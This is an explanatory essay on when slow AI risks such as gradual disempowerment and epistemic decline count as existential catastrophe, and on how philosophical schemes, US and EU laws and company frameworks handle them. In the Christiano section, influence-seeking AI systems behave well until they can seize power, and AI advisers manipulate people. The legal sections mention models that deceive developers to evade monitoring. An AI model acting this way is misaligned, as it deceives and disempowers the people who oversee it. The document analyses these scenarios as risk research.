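# Defining the point of catastrophe for slow AI risks that have no single event

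## Catastrophe without a single event

A slow-onset risk is one whose harm builds up over years through many small changes, with no single event that marks it. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) risks have described two of this kind. In gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems take over work and decisions from them. In the other, a society loses its shared ability to tell truth from error. Either could happen without an attack, an accident or any deaths. Some writers still count the worst versions as existential catastrophes, a category that includes human extinction and comparably large losses of humanity's future prospects. But it is unclear when anyone could say that such a catastrophe had happened, and this problem of definition has practical consequences.

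### A country that hands over its decisions

Imaginary country A starts giving routine government work to AI agents, programs that make decisions and carry them out without a person approving each step. The United Arab Emirates announced a similar plan in April 2026, to move half of its government sectors, services and operations to such systems within two years, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to deploy Agentic AI across 50% of government within 2 years* (2026). The government launched the first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, at a retreat reported by Dubai Media Office. That plan is not a catastrophe, and the Emirates may well keep people firmly in charge. Country A, however, continues handing work to agents for forty years.

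By year 3 the procurement agents have cut costs, and the ministries that held back are hurrying to catch up. By year 8 most large firms run on AI advice, and when a board overrules it, the share price falls because the AI's strategy was better. In year 15 some officials want to change how the benefits agency works, but nobody there understands the system well enough to do it. Meanwhile, media companies have used AI to make entertainment that is very hard to put down, and it has shifted people's tastes and eventually their votes. In year 30 elections still take place on schedule, and the representatives ratify what the algorithms recommend. In year 40 a new party wins on a promise to rewrite the pension rules and discovers that it can't. Nobody has died of any of this, food is cheap, the hospitals are good, and most people say life is fine.

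Much of this story follows *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The elections in it come from *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a scenario set around 2049 in which democracy survives in form but not in substance.

It is unclear when, or whether, the country suffered a catastrophe. Something visibly failed in year 40, but the election only exposed a condition that already existed. Year 15 is a plausible date. Year 1 is a weak candidate, since an official could still have switched the agents off. Someone could also argue that the catastrophe never happened, because everyone is alive and eats well.

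The country has lost human influence, which is people's practical ability to shape, contest and change the decisions that govern their society. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use nearly the same idea in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, and sensibly add that people can have meaningful influence without supervising every action of a machine or understanding every part of it. People delegate all the time, and they keep their influence as long as they can still change the rules or take the job back.

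### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known version of the argument that such a drift could end in disaster. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

The argument starts from the observation that economies and governments now serve people tolerably well. There are exceptions, such as wars and pollution, but as 80,000 Hours points out, the human population has grown greatly, and people have become richer and live longer. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of cause. People have explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and institutions have also needed people in order to function. An army needs soldiers who obey, a treasury needs taxpayers with wages, and a firm needs staff who turn up. People can bargain with institutions that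 need them, and ordinary people have won a good deal from the powerful because they could withhold what was needed.

When AI replaces citizens' labour, a government that no longer depends on that labour has little incentive to give them representation, and people without jobs cannot apply pressure by striking. Citizens can still vote, but they lose the bargaining power that used to support their vote. This can happen without an AI system that schemes or disobeys. The handover to AI happens because each firm or ministry that adopts it does better than its rivals, so the rivals adopt it too.

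Institutions already pursue proxies for what people want, such as profit or hours of viewing. The gap between these proxies and what people want stays tolerable while humans pursue them somewhat clumsily. A much stronger optimiser pursuing the same proxies widens that gap.

The losses also reinforce one another. Economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and changes in culture alter what people buy and how they vote. A country therefore cannot count on its politics to repair its economy, because people are losing influence over politics for related reasons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an intermediate stage in this loop, in which the owners of AI accumulate economic power and turn it into political power. A few people might then have more influence than ever while most have less. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the result could be an "effectively irreversible"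 loss of human influence over the systems society depends on, and therefore the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which they class as an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that this is "often" the reason, which leaves room for other causes. Rich states spend heavily on pensioners and children, whom no employer needs, so law, habit and affection must also play a part. But pensioners vote, and the people who pay for them expect to grow old, so the example does not show that care would survive if almost nobody had any leverage.

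Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that every feedback loop in the story pushes in the same direction. He objects to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, on which many lesser harms from AI build up until society collapses, for the same reason. In both accounts, society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies have movements and counter-movements, and Jedlička expects these to change or reverse the course, perhaps with serious conflict.

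That seems right about the path, but it settles less about where the path could end, because opposition needs leverage and people are losing theirs. In the imaginary country, a protest movement in year 5 has plenty of leverage, while the party that wins in year 40 has little beyond its electoral mandate. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the backlash arrives while it can still work.

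People may also lose influence well before machines replace them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that human workers will first compete with teams made up of a person and an AI. If these teams win on efficiency but their output departs from the values that people working alone would have expressed, the drift begins while everyone still has a job, so a count of jobs would not detect it.

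### What the argument leaves open

Kulveit and colleagues do not say how much influence people must lose before the loss is a catastrophe. "Effectively irreversible" is just as vague, because it doesn't specify who would be unable to reverse the loss, with what means, or over how long. A parliament might have no hope of regaining control within one term but a fair chance over thirty years. It is also unclear how many systems people would have to lose control of, since they might keep firm control of the state but lose the economy entirely.

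Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter condition. They count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence or temporary delegation is not enough, so the helplessness of the officials in year 15 would not count by itself. But they don't set a threshold (a level of some quantity beyond which a different judgement or duty applies, like the legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood). They write influence at time t as a quantity H(t) between 0 (none) and 1 (strong), and they say openly that the scale has no calibration and no universal cut-off.

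It is not certain that losing human influence would be bad. 80,000 Hours grants that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management, and that humanity might one day choose to leave the future to successors it considers worthy. The organization worries instead about a handover that nobody intended and few would endorse. If that is the worry, the test for catastrophe has to include how people lost their influence and what they got in exchange, as well as how much they lost.

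### Losing the ability to notice

A society can also lose knowledge without any dramatic event. Epistemic health is a society's ability to find out what is true and to notice and correct its errors. It depends on people such as reporters who check events firsthand and auditors who can recalculate a figure from scratch.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a form of damage in which one AI system reports some news, other AI systems take in the report and spread it, and the traditional checks on who said something and whether anyone can verify it may stop working. Several reports that all derive from one then look like independent confirmations. People may also come to depend completely on AI as the expert in fields they can no longer follow. If most inquiry runs through similar systems, people will frame problems and weigh evidence in similar ways, and will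 probably miss the same things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes an extreme version in which people's beliefs depend almost entirely on which AI systems they interact with most.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that individuals' reliance on language models, which are AI systems trained on text, could lower a whole society's standards for knowledge. Some people stop gathering and testing evidence for themselves because a model does it for them. Once enough people have done this, the society's shared knowledge is less well justified, and the lower standard becomes normal for everyone else. People who no longer understand a subject are then badly placed to oversee the error-prone systems that handle it. This is an argument about what could happen, and nobody has yet observed it in a whole society.

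Suppose that in the imaginary country, the last tax auditor who could check a return by hand retires in year 18. The tax agent may well make fewer mistakes than she did. But if it starts to misjudge one kind of taxpayer, nobody will find out except through another agent. People can lose influence without losing epistemic health, or the reverse. They might understand their country's position perfectly and be unable to change it, or vote freely with no idea of what is going wrong. The loss of epistemic health is peculiar because it keeps people from noticing other losses, and eventually from noticing that they have lost epistemic health too.

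### Three dates

People arguing about when a slow catastrophe happened tend to confuse three dates. Suppose someone could measure H(t), and the country had agreed to call any value below 0.3 a severe loss.

- The date of severity is the first year in which H(t) falls below 0.3.
- The date of irreversibility is the first year from which nothing that people could realistically do would secure a lasting return above 0.3.
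- The date of knowledge is the first year in which someone has good enough evidence to say that severity or irreversibility has arrived.

These can come in almost any order. Suppose H is 0.6 in year 18, when the last officials who could run the state without the agents retire, and their departure makes the decline irreversible. Influence keeps falling, and H drops below 0.3 in year 26. The failed pension reform in year 40 gives the first solid evidence. A historian could reasonably date the catastrophe to either year 18 or year 26, and newspapers would probably date it to year 40. If the country had instead kept a reserve of trained officials, H might still have fallen below 0.3 in year 26 but climbed back to 0.7 by year 45. A generation would have lost most of its say, which is severe but not irreversible.

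The level of influence alone does not show whether the loss is final. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that similar losses can be temporary in one setting and permanent in another, because different means of restoration remain. The date of irreversibility is close to what the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls the point of no return. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* describes this as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much, which may come years before any famous milestone.

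The date at which people could know that the catastrophe has happened is the hardest to set. Evidence of severity could arrive at about the same time as the loss, if someone had been tracking suitable indicators of influence. Irreversibility is much harder to support because it is a claim about every future attempt at recovery. Forty years of failure show that recovery is difficult, but not that it is impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about collapsed civilisations that have not recovered by a given date. A low estimated chance of recovery doesn't prove irreversibility either, since the estimate expresses uncertainty about whether recovery will happen. A single lasting reform would refute the claim. If a country has also lost its epistemic health, its people may never be able to tell that the catastrophe has happened.

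### Why the choice of date matters

A lawyer reviewing the imaginary country's history would find forty years of lawful procurement decisions and no obvious day on which a harm occurred. Legislators concerned with severity would write rules about repair, specifying who must restore what once people have lost a certain amount of control. If they were concerned with irreversibility, they would write rules to preserve the ability to change course, such as a duty to maintain that reserve of officials. Those rules would have to apply while life still looked normal.

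Forecasters run into trouble sooner. Asked for the chance of gradual disempowerment by 2060, one might answer 60% and another 5% while expecting exactly the same future, because one is thinking of a severe loss and the other of a permanent one. There is an accounting trap as well. It is natural to estimate existential risk by taking the chance of some enormous disaster and multiplying it by the chance that humanity never recovers. Sienicki and Sienicki write out the full sum, in which E is a permanent existential outcome and C is a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe:

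P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C has a 10% chance of happening and that humanity avoids E in four out of five such cases. The catastrophe branch then contributes 2% to the risk of E. If slow disempowerment without any such catastrophe contributes another 3%, the total is 5%, and a forecaster who counted only events has missed more than half of the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki require anyone who drops the slow disempowerment term to state openly that they assume it is zero.

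Deciding whether to act may not require a date for the catastrophe. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that the reserve of officials costs 40 units over forty years, that permanently losing self-government would be as bad as losing 10,000 units, and that the reserve lowers the chance of this loss by one percentage point. The calculation, which uses no date of catastrophe, gives an expected benefit of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. This is more than 40, so the country should fund the reserve.

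Someone had to decide which outcome to assign the figure of 10,000. If it is assigned to permanent loss, safeguards are worth buying before the loss becomes irreversible and worth very little afterwards. If it is assigned to severe loss, repair stays valuable for as long as it is possible. The result also depends on who does the calculation. A ministry considering its next AI contract will weigh its own costs and benefits, and will nearly always find the contract worth signing.

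A threshold that binds all the ministries avoids this problem, because once the stated level is passed they must stop and review, whether or not they have made a fresh calculation or agree about the odds. The drawback is that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so it will hold up some harmless contracts and let some harmful ones through. If the aim is prevention, the threshold also has to be set so that the country reaches it with enough time to act before the date of irreversibility, which probably means acting long before anyone could prove that a catastrophe was under way.

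## Slow outcomes in classifications of existential risk

Setting a threshold for a slow catastrophe requires knowing which outcomes it should guard against. Philosophers have classified such outcomes for more than twenty years. The main classifications all allow for some slow outcomes, but they differ on which ones count and on whether these must culminate in an event.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

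Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It sorts these outcomes into four classes, three of which refer to posthumanity, a stage at which technology has taken civilisation far beyond present human limits.

- A bang is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate. Examples include nuclear war, an engineered virus and a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the solar system into a giant calculator.
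- In a crunch, human life continues but never becomes posthuman. Civilisation might collapse after using up the coal and oil it would need to rebuild, or a world government might stop technological progress for good.
- In a shriek, civilisation becomes posthuman but realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. One person's mind, copied into a computer, might make itself superintelligent and run the world to its own taste.
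- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything people value. Evolution might do this, if colonisers that spend all their resources on further colonising crowd out everyone else. A slow conquest by hostile aliens is the other example.

Only two of Bostrom's classes, bangs and whimpers, are defined partly by speed. Crunches and shrieks are defined purely by outcome, so either could happen overnight or over centuries. Bostrom also applies the speed criterion unevenly. He classes alien conquest as a whimper because a civilisation spread across space would take a long time to destroy. But he lists runaway global warming as a bang, and he left the gradual loss of human fertility off the list of bangs only because he thought it too unlikely. None of the four classes properly covers humanity dying out slowly before it becomes posthuman.

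A slow outcome can still be urgent. A whimper might take ages to play out, but Bostrom warns that decisions people make fairly soon could set civilisation on a course that makes one unavoidable. The only feasible way to avoid some whimpers may be to stop the chain of events from starting.

### The later schemes

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, removed speed from the definitions. The new classes depend on technological maturity, which means close to the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Human extinction now covers any extinction before maturity, fast or slow. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in an irreparably flawed way that yields only a small part of the possible value. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with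 good prospects and later loses them permanently.

The two whimpers of 2002 are now in different classes. Harmful competition among machine intelligences belongs to flawed realisation, under the subclass "ephemeral realisation", because civilisation starts well but the way it matured makes its later decay inevitable. Hostile aliens belong to subsequent ruination. Bostrom thinks people today need not worry about subsequent ruination, since all they can do about it is leave their successors a good starting position. This division seems more useful than one based on speed, because it separates the slow declines that present choices could prevent from those they could not.

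The philosopher Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020) sorts catastrophes by what they lock in, which can be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". Ord then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, as EA Forum's *Dystopia* explains. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants but people cannot coordinate to escape, much as fishermen can empty a lake that each of them would rather preserve. An enforced dystopia, like the regime in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, is one that some people want and impose on the rest. A desired dystopia is one that most people want. Ord's examples of desired dystopias, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, include a world that never recognises some serious injustice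 and one in which people replace themselves with machines incapable of feeling.

### One scenario under each scheme

Suppose every country follows the same path as the imaginary country A. Over forty years, people everywhere lose their influence, and they never regain it. They stay comfortable, and AI systems develop technology to maturity without them.

| Scheme | Where the scenario falls | What decides it |
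|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Shriek or whimper, if most value is lost | Whether the flaw is there when civilisation becomes posthuman or develops afterwards |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Flawed realisation, or no existential catastrophe | How much value the mature civilisation produces |
| Ord | Unrecoverable dystopia, or no existential catastrophe | How much of humanity's potential survives |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Existential catastrophe | Whether people have permanently lost their influence |

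The sharpest disagreement is over a future in which AI systems lead rich, happy lives of their own. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species, so a flourishing machine civilisation could fulfil humanity's potential even if human beings had no say in anything. Kulveit and colleagues would still call this an existential catastrophe.

Comfortable worlds are also hard to classify. According to the EA Forum, a classical utilitarian might call a world dystopian even if everyone in it lived as well as the most privileged people do today, provided that it was permanent and something vastly better had been possible. Bostrom concedes that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require value judgements of this kind, whereas extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria. Most slow AI scenarios fall into the categories that require value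 judgements, which is one reason people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether a catastrophe has happened.

The kind of dystopia can also change while people continue to lose influence. In year 8, firms hand decisions to AI because their rivals do, which resembles the early stage of an undesired dystopia. It may start to look enforced if the owners of the AI later block the pension reform, or desired if most voters are content with the result. The number of people who want their situation therefore does not reliably show how much control over it they have lost.

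### Decisive events and accumulated damage

Ord treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that are bad in total. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes this view as typical of a field whose researchers picture AI catastrophes as abrupt.

A decisive event, in Ord's sense, need not be dramatic. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, Ord writes that present actions might all but lock in a climate disaster for later centuries, in which case the present could be the time of the existential catastrophe. Ord also compares a locked-in future to parents' decision not to educate their child, which causes no suffering at first. In a hypothetical country, the retirement of the last officials who could run the state without AI might be decisive in this sense, even if the press did not report it.

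Ord's definition is hard to apply when no step is decisive. If the officials leave one at a time, and each departure lowers the chance of recovery by a percentage point or two, there may be no single event that counts as the catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which lesser harms build up to a collapse, borrows its stages from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another:

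1. Many separate AI systems cause local disturbances. A bug in one model, for instance, might break other systems that rely on it.
2. The disturbances spread along particular connections, as a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in a market.
3. Damage from different sources compounds. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance.
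4. Society loses so much of its ability to correct itself that a modest further shock pushes it into collapse.

A scenario set in 2040 combines these stages. Civilisation still functions at that point, but automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Hackers have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, surveillance is everywhere, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

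Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to restore order together. Errors in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

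The scenario makes a global breakdown easy to imagine but does less to show that it would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Tight connections explain why a collapse could reach everywhere, but not why nobody would rebuild. COVID-19 is also an awkward example to use in arguing for permanence, since most of the economies it disrupted recovered.

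### The trigger and the missing threshold

Under the accumulative hypothesis, damage builds up slowly "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse", so the catastrophe could still be dated to the day of the grid attack. Gradual disempowerment does not require such an event, because people can lose the last of their influence while every power station is running normally.

Even in the kind of case Kasirzadeh describes, the date of the trigger may be the wrong date for the catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society can absorb any shock smaller than its resilience, R, and that accumulated damage lowers R from 100 by 2 points a year. A shock of size 40 arrives in year 24, when R is 52, and the society recovers. A second shock of the same size arrives in year 35, when R is 30, and permanently destroys it. If the second shock had come in year 29, when R was 42, the society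 would have survived. The date of the collapse depends partly on when shocks happen to arrive, but resilience declines throughout, so people trying to prevent the collapse would have done better to track R.

They would also need to know what value of R is too low. Kasirzadeh refers repeatedly to critical thresholds but, in a footnote, expressly leaves their values to other work. The footnote also contains Kasirzadeh's suggestion that thresholds be based on risk assessments, historical precedents and expert consensus, and updated as AI and society change. These are sensible sources, but they do not yield a number. The paper also leaves open which early warning signs would show that a society was getting close to a threshold.

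### Whimpers, boring apocalypses and unsexy risks

In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes a slow AI failure that needs no triggering event. He tells two connected stories. The first, "going out with a whimper", starts from the gap between what people want and the proxies used to measure it. For example, a police force might use machine learning to lower reported crime and end up discouraging people from reporting crimes.

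In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice such failures and fix the measures. Eventually fixing them becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people automate that too, again with measurable targets. Investors who try to use their wealth to change the world end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. States that slow the process fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and educated observers honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano writes that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

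This explains how a society could pass the point of catastrophe without agreeing that it had, which Kasirzadeh's scenario does not. The word "whimper" can mislead, because Bostrom's whimper begins only after a posthuman civilisation has arisen, whereas Christiano's begins with ordinary companies and police forces.

The second story ends "with a bang". Some AI systems may come to seek influence and behave well as long as being useful is the best way to get it. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, the systems' incentives change, and the breakdown probably comes during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. Even in this story, the catastrophe becomes unavoidable, or nearly so, before anyone sees it. Christiano also allows for a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored.

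In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave a reason why people might be unable to undo such a change. Once they have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers, AIs that do not want the change undone will be doing almost everything.

Other researchers have looked for slow causes outside AI. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, first published in 2018, object that the field concentrates on discrete events that could kill everyone within a short time. They accept Bostrom's account of the outcomes to avoid but think researchers have studied too few of the routes to them. They propose treating existential risk as a product:

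existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, such as a new virus. A vulnerability is a weakness within human systems, such as public distrust of health authorities, and exposure is how far the hazard can reach that weakness. If a society halves a vulnerability that many hazards act through, it halves the risk from all of them, including hazards that nobody has thought of.

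AI can change several of these terms at once. Liu and colleagues note that AI surveillance might help catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also reveal nuclear forces that had been safely hidden and help a totalitarian regime repress people. Unemployment and computer-generated propaganda might not be catastrophic in themselves, but they could damage international cooperation so badly that governments could no longer deal with other threats.

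The formula fits gradual disempowerment less well. If a hazard has to come from outside, a society that faces no such hazard has no risk, however vulnerable it is. In the imaginary country, the loss of influence makes the society more vulnerable to other disasters, but it is also the harm itself.

Karin Kuhlemann's 2019 work on "unsexy" risks helps explain why such cases get less attention. In this account, sexy risks tend to start suddenly and fit within an established field of expertise, while unsexy risks build up gradually and span many fields. Kuhlemann's main example of an unsexy risk is overpopulation. Gradual disempowerment has features of both, because AI is a very fashionable subject but few people take an interest in the slow shift of authority inside a benefits agency.

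### The objection that "existential" has lost its meaning

"Existential" may seem a strange word for a category that includes outcomes in which people are comfortable but have no political influence, since nobody's existence is in danger. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, has some sympathy with this complaint but thinks it is only about terminology. If the word is wrong, researchers should find a better one, but they would still need to define the wider concept. Greaves adds that the concept could be said to concern the existence of a flourishing future for humanity.

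Writers may use "existential catastrophe" for every serious long-term harm. Convergence Analysis therefore recommends that they keep the term for the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential, and write "extinction" when they mean extinction.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a more serious objection to Bostrom's definition. Under it, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, along with extinction in a nuclear war. They suspect few people would accept this, and they argue that the definition depends on the values of a small, unrepresentative group. They want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which kinds of society are good.

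The objection is strongest against permanent stagnation. Someone can think it terrible for people to lose control of their government forever without having any view about space colonies or posthuman minds, so the case against gradual disempowerment does not depend on the values that Cremer and Kemp criticise. But even if the two kinds of study were separated, setting a threshold for human influence would still require a value judgment about how much influence people should keep. Cremer and Kemp would want the public to help make that judgment through deliberative democratic processes.

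## Why laws and incident records look for events

Laws in California and New York set thresholds for catastrophic AI harm in casualties and dollars. These laws are event-based frameworks, which count a harm only when someone can tie it to a dated incident. Most company safety policies and public records of AI failures work in a similar way. This focus on events comes from the usual method of calculating risk.

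### The standard formula

Engineers, insurers and regulators commonly write:

risk = probability of an event × severity of its consequences

If a flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would do $2 billion of damage, the expected loss is $20 million a year. A barrier that reliably stops the flood is worth building if it costs $5 million a year. This calculation needs a dated event, because the probability is a rate per year, and a count of the harm. The cause must also be known if anyone is to prevent the event or pay for the damage.

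By year 15, the loss of influence in the imaginary country A is already under way, so it makes little sense to ask how likely it is to happen. The uncertainty is about how far it will go and whether people can reverse it. The loss results from several thousand procurement decisions, all lawful and most of them sensible. Nobody has agreed on a unit for measuring the harm.

An analyst can still quantify a gradual loss. She could invent an event, such as human influence falling below 0.3 before 2060, and estimate its probability, or she could add up the loss over time. If influence falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.2 over forty years, the accumulated shortfall is ½ × 0.6 × 40 = 12 influence-years. But both methods require somebody to choose a scale for influence first, and the first method also requires a threshold. Deaths and dollars are much easier to use because people already know how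 to count them.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

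- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Country A's decline meets none of these conditions. People who can't change their pension rules have not been killed or injured, and they have not lost property in a single incident. The benefits agent has not evaded anyone's control, since the ministry assigned it the job. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so a federal agency could lawfully hand over all its decisions to AI without creating a catastrophic risk under this law.

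The single-incident condition limits the law even when people die. If a model contributed to 100 separate incidents that killed 40 people each, none would reach the threshold, despite 4,000 deaths in total. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft had a higher casualty figure of 100 people but covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A course of conduct can last for years, so that wording might have covered the 4,000 deaths, but it would not have covered a loss of influence in which nobody died.

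Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Most of these incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come true. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of a single incident. The reporting form must include the incident's date.

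These definitions are unlikely to widen on their own. Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act used a slightly different test, "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion in property damage. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's definition. The amendments take effect on January 1, 2027. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report, but they must report much the same things. From 2028, New York's financial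 regulator, which will run the scheme, must publish an annual report that includes any recommended updates to the law. The regulator could use the report to propose a wider definition, which the legislature would have to adopt.

### The European definitions

The European Union's AI Act contains a definition of "serious incident" and a much wider one of "systemic risk".

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One victim can be enough. If the benefits agent in country A began refusing claims from one ethnic group, that would probably qualify.

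The officials' inability to change the system is harder to classify as an incident or malfunction, because the system is working as intended. A lawyer might argue that the agency was breaking the Act's requirement of human oversight for high-risk systems, which include those that assess eligibility for public benefits. That argument seems worth making, but the lawyer would still have to identify an incident or malfunction.

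Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents, though the definition of "serious incident" was written for AI systems rather than the models inside them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a wider reading, in the EU's code of practice and the European Commission's guidance, that includes cybersecurity breaches. Neither document binds companies or courts, but LawAI finds the wider reading compelling because incident reports are meant to help identify and reduce systemic risk, and relying only on the literal wording could defeat that purpose. The same reasoning might one day support reports about slow harms, but it would require reading "incident" much more broadly than usual.

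Systemic risk, by contrast, does not require an incident. It is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The definition includes no date or death toll, and "actual" effects can include those of a process already under way. The Act's preamble also mentions negative effects on democratic processes. Both the loss of human influence and damage to epistemic health could therefore qualify.

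The Commission's July 2025 code of practice puts this into effect for the companies that sign it. They must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Here, loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so an obedient agent doesn't count. Harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, is closer to epistemic damage, but it doesn't cover country A, which loses its last tax auditor without anyone trying to distort anything.

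Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power. The code lists features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, including high velocity and being difficult or impossible to reverse. A slow-onset risk may well be hard or impossible to reverse, even though it lacks high velocity.

### Company thresholds

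SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes thresholds for identifying models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The leading companies had written such frameworks before the law required them. The thresholds concern what a model can do, so a model can cross one before anyone is harmed. But the harms these thresholds are meant to prevent are mostly sudden and very large.

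The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be either instantaneous or irremediable. A permanent loss of influence is irremediable, so it would not be excluded merely for being slow. It would probably still fail the requirements that a risk be measurable and severe, because nobody has a calibrated measure of influence and severity depends on casualties and money. The same version dropped persuasion from the tracked capabilities and left it to OpenAI's other policies.

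Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, gave similar figures for a catastrophe, but also required that an AI model directly cause the devastation and that it would not have happened without the model. Few slow harms could meet both requirements. If one company's model disappeared from country A, the ministries would buy a rival's, and the decline would continue. Later versions of the policy rely on thresholds for particular capabilities, such as helping to make weapons and automating AI research.

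Google DeepMind comes closest to covering epistemic harm. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the expected result. A model used to mislead voters on a large scale might reach this threshold, but a model so reliable that people stop checking it would not, even though it could damage epistemic health just as much.

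### Proof that the danger is imminent

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

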